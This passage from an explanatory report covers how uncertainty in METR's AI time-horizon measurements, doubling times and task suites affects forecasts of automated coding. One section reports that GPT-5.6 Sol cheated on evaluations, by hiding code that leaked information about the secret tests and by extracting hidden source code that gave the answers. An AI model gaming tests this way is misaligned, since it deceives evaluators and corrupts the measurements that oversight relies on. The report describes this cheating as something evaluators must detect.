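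The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gives the revised inputs. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He also reduced the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because Time Horizon 1.1 showed a faster trend. These and smaller changes moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, who chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

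A steady exponential shows roughly how much each input contributes to the forecast. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% time horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Late 2031 | Early 2030 |
| 1 year | Early 2031 | Late 2029 |

Cutting the requirement to a third saves about nine months at the slower pace and six at the faster one. The shorter doubling time saves more, because it applies to all 11 or 12 doublings. Even with both changes, steady exponential growth reaches the requirement more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The remaining difference must come mainly from accelerating growth, the part of the forecast that METR's data support least.

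The requirement itself is a judgement. Opus 4.6 made Kokotajlo think that automated coding would require less than previously assumed, but it did not show that one year of work is enough. The 80% reliability level adds more uncertainty, because Moss's tenfold correction would delay the date by another 13 months if time horizons keep doubling every four months.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the method was serviceable but had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also pointed out that people disagree strongly about how superexponentially time horizons will grow with effective compute, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They have since added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates. They found this somewhat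 encouraging but remained very uncertain.

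## Working out what the unmeasured tail does to medians, probabilities and dates

Two forecasters who disagree completely about what lies above a measurement ceiling can still report the same median, but they are much less likely to report the same chance of passing a threshold far above the ceiling. Anyone using a forecast therefore needs to know which of its figures depend on the unmeasured tail, which is the probability the forecaster places above the range of reliable measurement.

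### When the median is safe

The median is the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster gives the best current model a 25% chance of a time horizon below 8 hours, a 35% chance of 8 to 16 hours, and a 40% chance of more than 16 hours, the most the evaluation can measure. If the forecaster spreads the 35% evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 13 hours. The top 40% could all be at 20 hours or all at 2,000 hours without changing the median, because it depends only on how much probability is above it.

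Now suppose the three chances are 15%, 25% and 60%. The median must be above 16 hours, but the test results don't show how far above, so any single figure depends on how the forecaster spreads the 60%. If the forecaster spreads it evenly on a log scale from 16 to 32 hours, the median is about 18 hours. If the range is 16 to 1,024 hours instead, the median is 32 hours.

It takes less probability above the ceiling to affect a higher percentile. The 80th percentile is safe only if less than 20% of the probability is above the ceiling, and the 90th only if less than 10% is. In the first example, the median is safe but the 80th percentile is not.

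Forecasts for a future date depend even more on the unmeasured tail, because they include growth that hasn't happened yet. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, so nearly 80% of the probability was above METR's later ceiling of 16 hours. The median came from extending a trend, and METR's suite could not have confirmed it.

### Two tails through the same two points

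Cotra's forecast also had an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. To estimate the chance of a time horizon above 100 hours, a reader has to choose a curve that passes through both figures and continues beyond them.

A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time horizon follows a normal bell curve. The 80th percentile of a normal curve is 0.842 standard deviations above its centre, so the standard deviation s of the natural logarithm is:

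s = ln(40/24) ÷ 0.842 = 0.607

The 90th percentile is 1.282 standard deviations above the centre:

24 × e^(0.607 × 1.282) ≈ 52 hours

A time horizon of 100 hours is 2.35 standard deviations above the centre (ln(100/24) ÷ 0.607), so the chance of exceeding it is about 0.9%.

The Student t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, especially when a setting called its degrees of freedom is low. With three degrees of freedom, its 80th percentile is 0.978 units above the centre, so matching the same two points requires a unit of 0.522. The same steps give a 90th percentile of about 56 hours and a 3.6% chance of exceeding 100 hours.

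| Quantity | Lognormal | Student t on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 90th percentile | 52 hours | 56 hours |
| 99th percentile | 98 hours | 257 hours |
| Chance of more than 100 hours | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Chance of more than 167 hours | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| Mean | 29 hours | Infinite |

The two forecasts' 90th percentiles differ by only 8%, or about two weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. But their probabilities of exceeding 100 hours differ by a factor of four, and their probabilities of exceeding 167 hours, a month of work, differ by a factor of about 24.

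A difference of this size can change a decision. Suppose being unprepared for 100-hour time horizons would cost a company 50 times as much as preparing for them. Preparing is worth the cost if the chance of those horizons is above 2%, so the company should prepare if it uses the Student t curve but not if it uses the lognormal.

The lognormal suits a forecaster who knows how large their errors usually are. A Student t curve suits one who is unsure, because averaging normal curves of different widths can produce it. Few people have made enough forecasts of AI progress to know their usual error, which is a reason to prefer the heavier tail. By March, Cotra's best guess for the end of the year was already above 100 hours, and the lognormal gives less than a 1% chance of such a result. Cotra had not stated a probability for it in January, so the mistake would come from a reader filling in the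 tail with a lognormal.

Past results are unlikely to show which tail is right. In 100 independent forecasts of this kind, about one result would exceed the equivalent of 100 hours under the lognormal curve, and about four would under the Student t curve. No one has 100 independent forecasts of AI time horizons to check, so a forecaster should report the probability under both curves.

The mean in hours is even more sensitive to the tail. Moving 1% of the probability from 100 hours to 10,000 hours raises the mean by 99 hours and leaves the median unchanged. The Student t curve has no finite mean in hours, because the probability of very long time horizons falls too slowly to offset their length. Counting every time horizon above a work year (2,000 hours) as 2,000 hours gives a mean of about 38 hours, and raising that limit to ten work years gives 52. Neither limit comes from the data, so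 a mean in hours is a poor summary of what anyone has measured.

### Turning an error in hours into months

If time horizons grow exponentially, an error in today's time horizon becomes an error in time:

error in months = log₂(ratio) × doubling time in months

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12.5 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the interval covers about 15 months of progress.

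| Error in the time horizon | Ratio | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's correction to its fitting procedure, at most | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| METR's usual margin, in one direction | 2 | 1 | 4 months | 6.4 months |
| Same error in all human times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Whole interval for Opus 4.6 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 15 months | 23 months |

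The last column uses METR's doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The same error shifts the date further when progress is slower, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown should also widen the range of dates.

A fixed number of months can correct for the gap between two quantities only if they grow at the same rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At four months per doubling, these gaps equal 20 and 21 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If it doubled every eight months, it would take 40 months to reach the extrapolated level, and the extrapolated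 figure would have risen further by then.

### When models reach a work month

The time until models reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

T = D × log₂(H/h)

Here h is the current time horizon, H is the target horizon and D is the doubling time. An error in h shifts the forecast date by the same amount however far away H is, but an error in D adds to the date error with every doubling, so it matters more for distant targets. If the true doubling time is 4.4 months instead of 4, a target four doublings away arrives 1.6 months later than forecast, and one nine doublings away arrives 3.6 months later.

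Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a target of 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a little over 15 months, which gives a date of May 2027.

Each row of the table below changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. The rows for the starting level use the ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The rows for the doubling time use the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives for METR's trend since 2023. In the rows for the curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

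| Input changed | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level: 66 or 5.3 hours | July 2026 | October 2027 | 15 months |
| Doubling time: 107 or 161 days | March 2027 | October 2027 | 7 months |
| Curve: doublings 10% shorter or longer each time | March 2027 | July 2027 | 4 months |

The starting level matters most here because the target is only about four doublings away. If the errors in the starting level and the doubling time are independent and roughly normal, a forecaster can combine them by adding their squares:

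date error² ≈ (D × level error)² + (n × doubling-time error)²

Here n is the number of doublings still needed, and the level error is in doublings. If we treat each 95% interval as about four standard deviations wide, uncertainty in the starting level contributes 3.7 months and uncertainty in the doubling time contributes 1.7 months. Together they give a standard deviation of 4.1 months. Knowing the doubling time perfectly would reduce this only to 3.7 months, so for this target a better measurement of the newest model would help more than a longer history.

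In practice the errors are correlated. If the newest result is too high, it makes the starting level too high and the fitted doubling time too short, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

The order is different over longer periods. The next table applies the same changes to the time horizon one year and three years after February 2026.

| Input changed | After one year | After three years |
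|---|---|---|
| None | 96 hours | 6,100 hours |
| Starting level | 42 to 530 hours | 2,700 to 34,000 hours |
| Doubling time | 58 to 128 hours | 1,300 to 14,500 hours |
| Curve | 81 to 125 hours | 1,300 to 45 million hours |

After one year, the starting level makes a twelvefold difference, the doubling time a twofold difference and the curve even less. After three years, the curve matters most by far. Readers should not take the 45 million hours literally, since the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 40 months. But with a change of only 5% per doubling, the range after three years is still 2,400 to 39,000 hours, a larger ratio than either other input produces.

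In this example, the starting level and the doubling time contribute about equally to the forecast's error after three years, but only because Opus 4.6 was so poorly measured. If a model's time horizon is known to within METR's usual factor of two, the doubling time becomes the larger source of error after about 21 months. Doubt about which period to use for the trend has a similar effect. METR gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. With those as the limits, the doubling time becomes the larger source of error after about 20 months, even with the wide interval for Opus 4.6.

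Later results have narrowed the range. If the best models started at 12 hours in February and doubled every four months, they would reach about 40 hours in September. That matches the report Faisal relayed that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, finishes tasks about a work week long. A starting level of 66 hours now looks much too high, because it would have put the best models above 200 hours by then.

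Faisal also gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. Restarting the forecast from 40 hours in September leaves 2.1 doublings to reach 167 hours, which gives a date of April or May 2027. This is almost the same as the earlier date, but it depends less on the doubling time because fewer doublings are left. If the new starting level is off by a factor of two, the date would still move by 3.6 months in either direction.

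### When a revised tail moves the median date

With a fixed doubling time and target, each possible time horizon today corresponds to one date, and longer horizons give earlier dates. The median horizon therefore gives the median date, and the upper end of the interval gives the earliest date in the range. If testing on longer tasks had lowered the upper end for Opus 4.6 from 66 to 24 hours without changing the median of 12, the earliest date would have moved from July 2026 to January 2027, and the median date would have stayed in May 2027.

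The chance of reaching a target by a particular date can still change. To see which targets are affected, a forecaster can divide each one by the growth expected before the deadline. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 5.7-fold in the ten months from February to December 2026. A 40-hour time horizon in December therefore requires one of about 7 hours in February, and a 100-hour time horizon requires about 18 hours.

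The 7 hours is within the range METR could measure, but the 18 hours is above the ceiling. Suppose the forecaster uses half a bell curve on the log scale for values below 12 hours and a wider half for those above, matching the published interval. The chance of reaching 40 hours by December is then about 90%, and the chance of reaching 100 hours is about 33%. Lowering the upper end of the interval from 66 to 24 hours leaves the chance of 40 hours unchanged but reduces the chance of 100 hours to about 14%. So in February, a question about week-long (40-hour) tasks could have a well-supported answer even though a question about 100-hour tasks did not.

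If the current time horizon is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 hours, a target of 160 hours is five, four, three, two or one doublings away, respectively. At a fixed four months per doubling, the target dates are 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 months away, with a median of 12. Reducing the top two starting values to 28 hours moves the two earliest dates to about 10 months away but leaves the median at 12. When the doubling time is uncertain, the median date can move too.

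Now let the doubling time be either three or six months, also with equal probability:

| Current time horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 months | 30 months |
| 10 hours | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
| 40 hours | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80 hours | 3 months | 6 months |

The median of these ten equally likely dates is again 12 months. If the top two values fall to 28 hours, their dates become 7.5 months at the faster pace and 15 at the slower one, and the overall median moves to 15 months, even though the median time horizon is still 20 hours. The median date moves because, at the slower pace, models reach the target within a year only if they start at 40 hours or more, and none of the revised values is that high.

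Revising the tail can also move the median date if more than half the probability for today's time horizon is above the ceiling, because it can then change the median time horizon.

New results can also change the fitted trend. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell, which on its own would have made early dates less likely. But the model's estimate rose slightly, and METR's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Extended from the model's release, the trend reaches 167 hours after 558 days with the old figures and 442 with the new ones. The central date therefore moved almost four months earlier, nearly all of it because of the shorter doubling time.

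The late end of a forecast usually has other causes. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
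| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are just over two years apart and the 90th percentiles about 40 years apart. Uncertainty about current time horizons cannot explain dates as late as 2070. Lifland's 90th percentile is almost 41 years after the median, which is enough time for more than 100 doublings even at 4.5 months each. A forecast includes dates that late only if the forecaster sees some chance that progress slows greatly or that an Automated Coder needs something that longer time horizons do not provide. If the forecaster gives any chance to models never reaching the target, the forecast has no finite mean date, but it still has a median as long as that chance is below half.

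## Extending the measurement with longer tasks

For a target a few doublings away, a better measurement of the newest model narrows a forecast more than a longer history does. Adding longer tasks to the suite is the direct way to get one. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, already lists building tools to measure capabilities as they advance. METR published its longer suite on 20 November 2026, 196 days after announcing that Time Horizon 1.1 was unreliable above 16 hours. At the current doubling time of about 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 in that time.

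### Why long tasks take so long to make

METR can only use self-contained tasks, and few projects that take people a month are self-contained. The instructions have to include everything a colleague would normally explain along the way. The scoring program has to accept every correct solution, including ones the task's writer never thought of, and reject everything else. Both requirements are harder to meet for longer tasks, because a long project can succeed or fail in more ways.

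Timing people is the most expensive step. A rough formula for the number of tasks needed is:

standard error = 1 / (β × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of unrelated tasks, p is the model's chance of success on each, β is the slope of the success curve, and the result is in doublings. With a slope of 0.6 and tasks that the model solves half the time, 45 tasks are enough to measure a time horizon to within a factor of two with 95% confidence. This is a minimum, because it assumes that the slope is known. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, some of them closely related.

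Suppose each of the 45 tasks needs one successful human attempt. In METR's sets of longer tasks only about half of all attempts succeeded, so we can add one failure per success and assume that the person gave up halfway. At an assumed $100 an hour, the costs are:

| Length of each task | Paid hours | Cost | Growth in the best models' time horizon during one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 540 | $54,000 | Under 1% |
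| 40 hours (a week) | 2,700 | $270,000 | 5% |
| 167 hours (a month) | 11,300 | $1.1 million | 21% |
| 1,000 hours (six months) | 67,500 | $6.8 million | 220% |

An AI company could easily afford even the last row, though a nonprofit might not be able to. The time in the last column is harder to reduce. An evaluator can hire 45 people at once, but each still needs six months to finish a six-month task, and by then the best models' time horizon has more than tripled.

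The tasks also have to stay hard after the suite comes out. If the best time horizon today is h, building the suite takes B months, and the evaluator wants to use it for U months, then the longest tasks should take people at least:

h × 2^((B + U) / D)

Here D is the doubling time in months. If the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a test that takes nine months to build and is used for a year would need tasks that take people about 2,300 hours. That is more than a year of work, so no one could time people on these tasks within the nine months.

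MirrorCode is a set of long programming tasks that METR built with Epoch AI. In each task, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The original program supplies the right answers, which avoids much of the difficulty of scoring. But METR staff said that models had partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development.

### Checking the successes

Longer tasks do not help if a model passes them by cheating. When METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 in June 2026, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task,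 GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR thinks that the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore measure different time horizons for the same model on the same tasks, even if both caught all the cheating. This problem is separate from the measurement ceiling. A result that depends on how evaluators treat cheating could be too high or too low, so it should enter a trend as a range, not as a lower bound.

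Longer tasks also produce longer records for reviewers to check, and a hidden exploit may be a few lines in a record of many hours of work. With six runs of each of 45 tasks, reviewers would have up to 270 long records to read for every new model.

### The November 2026 update

METR's new suite, Time Horizon 2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The full title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues ends with "and are getting harder to measure", so METR did not think the new tasks fully solved the problem.

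The best-known result, for GPT-6 Astra, is about a work week (40 hours). Faisal, relaying The Information, gives no uncertainty interval. Anyone using the figure second-hand should allow for at least METR's usual factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 20 to 80 hours.

The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. This is evidence that the fast growth continued, but not that it sped up further.

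According to Faisal, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. An evaluator can estimate the human time of a task that no one has finished in several ways, each with its own weakness:

- Experts can guess. METR did this for most of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and about 80% of its guesses were within a factor of four.
- People can do parts of the task, and the evaluator can add up their times. The total will be too low if the difficulty lies in how the parts affect each other, as it does in debugging a complex system.
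- An analyst can infer difficulty from which models solve the task. But if the models' results determine a task's place on the scale, the scale cannot also serve as an independent test of how fast the models are improving.

Independent errors in the guesses of task length largely average out. If 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four, the typical error is about 1.6 doublings. Averaging over 45 tasks reduces this to 0.23 doublings, or less than a month of progress. Random errors still inflate estimates near the top of a suite, however. Errors that all the guesses share do not average out, so if METR's experts overestimated the length of every week-long task by 50%, the time horizon would be 0.6 doublings too high, or about two months of progress.

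A shared error can also look like a change in the pace of progress, because it affects only the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR has timed people on most tasks in that range. GPT-6 Astra came out about ten months later.

| True human time of tasks recorded as 40 hours | Doubling time from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
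| 20 hours | 5.2 months |
| 40 hours | 3.4 months |
| 80 hours | 2.6 months |

The middle row is close to the reported 3.6 months. The first row is about halfway between that figure and the old seven-month trend, and the last row would mean a clear acceleration. All three rows use the same test results, so a forecast based on the recent pace depends heavily on the estimated human times.

The figures in the update therefore differ in how much human evidence supports them:

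| Figure | Main basis | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons up to about eight hours | People whom METR timed | Skill of the people, failed attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra at about a work week | Estimated human times | A shared error in the estimates |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | Timed tasks for older models, mostly estimates for the newest | A shared error that looks like a change of pace |
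| Results on designing evaluations | Ratings by METR staff | Few tasks, and no conversion into hours |

Kinniment and colleagues include a section on robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty and timed people. For a forecaster, the most useful check is to recalculate the doubling time twice, once with every estimated human time halved and once with every one doubled, while leaving the measured times unchanged. If the doubling time hardly changes, the estimated pace of progress depends mainly on the measured times. If it changes as much as in the example above, forecasts should include that range of doubling times.

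### Tasks that call for judgment

METR also tested work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR rated Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently come close to METR's standard without being one that METR would use. Such ratings show that models are improving but not how fast, because no one knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to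 quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

These results limit what we can infer from a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and METR's main suite also consists of tasks that a program can check. The suite therefore favours the work that companies can most easily train models to do. Adding longer tasks of this kind allows the suite to measure longer time horizons but does not reduce this bias.

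Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

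People disagree about whether the gap shows that models lack judgment or that they lack background knowledge that employees have, which would also put a skilled newcomer at a disadvantage. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, was not surprised by the poor results and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Until then, a forecaster can say that models will probably finish month-long programming projects that have automatic tests by a certain date, but needs separate evidence to say that they will do a researcher's work for a month. A large part of that work is choosing what to investigate, which is close to what the models failed at when METR asked them to design evaluations.

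### Testing only the hardest tasks

An evaluator with little time can skip the tasks that a strong model will almost certainly solve. In June, METR (2026) wanted to find an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 quickly, so it tested the model on only 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research and development.

Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR could not set an upper bound, and said that doing so with capability tests alone would require more ready-to-use hard tasks.

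A test gives a useful upper bound on a model's time horizon only if the model fails often enough. Suppose that 38 unrelated tasks each take people 16 hours and that the slope is again 0.6. If a model solves 19 of them, its time horizon is probably between 7 and 36 hours. If it solves 34, the range is about 58 to 900 hours, and if it solves all 38, the range has no upper limit. A few dozen hard tasks can therefore give a useful estimate for a model that fails many of them, but little more than a lower bound for a model that solves most of them.

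METR also found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. But the test could not have distinguished on-trend progress from much faster progress. Mythos Preview came out about two months earlier, so at 131 days per doubling, the expected improvement was roughly half a doubling. If Mythos Preview solved half of the 38 tasks, half a doubling would add about three more, and a whole doubling, twice the expected progress, would add five or six.

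A new model that solves a task earlier models failed may not be more capable than they were. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will fail six attempts in a row about 53% of the time. A new model of the same ability then has about a 47% chance of solving the task at least once in six attempts, which would look like a new capability. This will happen more often the more tasks an evaluator selects because earlier models failed them. Rerunning both models on the same tasks, with equal numbers of attempts, avoids the problem.

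A forecaster can record the Mythos 5 result as censored, with the true value probably above the range of the tasks, and can use it as evidence that progress had not stopped by June. The result can't provide a time horizon in hours or show whether growth had accelerated. METR also judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on background information as well as the test, and said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

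Later pre-release evaluations used even fewer tasks. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test reasoning that no program can check. In the autumn, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this conclusion mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic, which also had the opportunity to edit the summary.

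A speedrun is better than a pass-or-fail task for comparing strong models, because better models can keep getting faster times long after all of them would have passed. But a single speedrun only shows how good a model is at that task. There is also no agreed way to convert a speedrun time into human hours, so a forecaster can use it to rank models but cannot add it to a trend in time horizons.

### Joining an old suite to a new one

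When an evaluator switches to a new task suite, the newest part of the trend comes from different tasks than the rest. A forecaster then has to separate growth in ability from any difference in how the two suites measure it. The simplest way is to take models measured on both suites and compare each model's results on the two, since the same model should have the same time horizon on each.

Suppose four models have taken both tests, and consider two ways the results might come out:

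| Time horizon on the old suite | New suite, every result 1.5 times as long | New suite, scale stretched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 8 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

In the middle column, dividing every new result by 1.5 converts it to the old scale, and the doubling time does not change. In the last column, the gap between old and new results widens as models get stronger. If time horizons doubled every four months on the old suite, they double about every 3.3 months on the new one. The strongest model has the same result in both columns, so comparing its old and new results alone would not show which column is right. If the next model scored 60 hours on the new suite, that would correspond to 40 hours on the old scale under the middle column and 31 under the last.

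METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 shows how many models can realistically be measured on both an old and a new version. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier time horizons, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. METR left out some models because they were no longer public and others because they had been far behind the best models when they came out. The oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The estimate for Opus 4.5 moved only slightly, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell by almost a fifth, so a close match on one model doesn't guarantee that the two trends agree.

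When METR introduced the new tasks, it also switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria system to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, an evaluator can run a few models on the old tasks with the new software. Any difference from the earlier results cannot be due to the new tasks.

If no model has taken both tests, statistics cannot fill the gap. A forecaster could try to fit:

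log₂ h = a + b × x + c × s

Here x is the release month, s is 0 for results from the old suite and 1 for results from the new one, and c is the difference between the scales. Suppose the old suite gives 4, 8 and 16 hours at months 0, 4 and 8, and the new one gives 48 and 96 hours at months 12 and 16. Within each suite the results double every four months, but they triple between months 8 and 12. The new suite may give results that are 1.5 times too long, or a real advance may have happened between those months. The data fit both explanations equally well. Ignoring the change of suite gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, which is too short if the first explanation is right. Testing one well-measured model from month 8 or earlier on the new suite could settle most of the question.

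*A common difficulty scale* can link tests even when no model has taken all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

All the values come from a single fit, which can place three tests on one scale if, for example, model A has taken tests 1 and 2 and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. The method does not assume anything about how performance depends on task length, so errors in the human times do not affect it. For the same reason, its scale is not in hours. Converting the scale to hours requires tasks with known human times, and beyond the longest of those tasks the conversion is again an assumption.

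Only models with middling scores on both the old and new task suites link the two well. A model that solves every old task or no new task provides almost no information about how much the suites differ in difficulty. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by keeping the old tasks and adding new ones, so that every model has some tasks near its own level. If the new tasks are much easier or harder than their human times suggest, the plot of difficulty against human time that Fithian recommends will bend where the new tasks begin.

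If the time horizons of models released before a change to the task suite jump too, that is the clearest sign that a jump in the trend comes from the change. Another sign is that success rates on the old tasks don't rise, as long as models still fail some of them, because a real advance should raise those rates as well. If the jump disappears when the analyst leaves out tasks with estimated human times, it probably comes from the estimates. And if the 50% time horizon jumps while the 80% one, which depends more on shorter tasks, stays on its old trend, the new long tasks are a likely cause, although a real gain limited to long tasks would look the same.

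## Using other evidence where time horizons are missing

Even with longer task suites, some models lack time horizons, because METR has skipped some public models and outsiders can't test the models that companies keep for internal use. Forecasters can estimate a missing time horizon from a proxy, which is another measure that has risen along with time horizons in the past. They have used benchmark scores, records of AI agents at work, revenue, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

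### From a proxy score to hours

The forecaster takes the models that have both a proxy score and a well-measured time horizon, and fits a line through them:

log₂ h = a + b × z + error

Here h is the time horizon, z is the proxy score and b is the number of times h doubles per point of z. The line gives a predicted time horizon for any model that has only a proxy score.

For example, suppose six models score 130, 135, 140, 145, 150 and 155, and the fitted line runs from 30 minutes at the lowest score to 16 hours at the highest. That is one doubling for every five points, so a model that scores 165 has a predicted time horizon of 64 hours. If models typically miss the line by half a doubling (s), the standard error of the prediction is:

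prediction error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (z₀ − z̄)² / Σ(z − z̄)²)

Here n is the number of models in the fit, z̄ is their average score and z₀ is the new model's score. Under the root, the 1 covers the new model's distance from the line, 1/n covers uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term covers uncertainty in its slope. This term grows quickly as the new score moves away from the average. At a score of 165, the standard error is 0.76 doublings. With only six models, s is uncertain too, so a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors each way, from 15 to 280 hours.

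A forecaster should use that whole range when fitting the trend, because entering 64 hours as a measured value would give a prediction the same weight as a test result. The range still leaves out errors that all the models share, such as errors in the human times. A forecaster can check the line by leaving out the two newest models that have both values, refitting it, and seeing how well it predicts their time horizons.

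### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most common proxy is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It works like the common difficulty scale in the previous section, so it can cover a model that METR never tested.

The ECI scores are estimates too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian version gives each AI model a range of plausible scores instead of a single value. To include that uncertainty in a time horizon estimate, a forecaster can draw a score from the range, draw a plausible line from the fit, use the line to convert the score to hours, and repeat this several thousand times.

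A single index can hide differences between kinds of work. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software engineering benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the overall scores imply that Astra's horizon is about 30% longer, while the software scores imply that Fable's is about 50% longer. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the software score is probably the better proxy, but converting it to a time horizon requires its own fitted line.

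Converting the strongest models' scores to hours requires extrapolation, because these models score higher than any model with a reliable time horizon. The top of the fitted line also depends on the noisiest measurements, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. In the six-model example, if the strongest model's time horizon is measured at twice its true value, the prediction at a score of 165 rises from 64 to about 112 hours.

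The relation may also bend because of the flat stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Suppose a doubling takes two index points in that range and six points above it. A straight line from 2 minutes to 16 hours would then average 4.2 points per doubling. It would predict about 113 hours for a model 12 points above the 16-hour mark, when the true value would be 64. Leaving out models with time horizons under 30 minutes avoids this error but leaves a shorter line and a wider interval.

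### Records of agents at work

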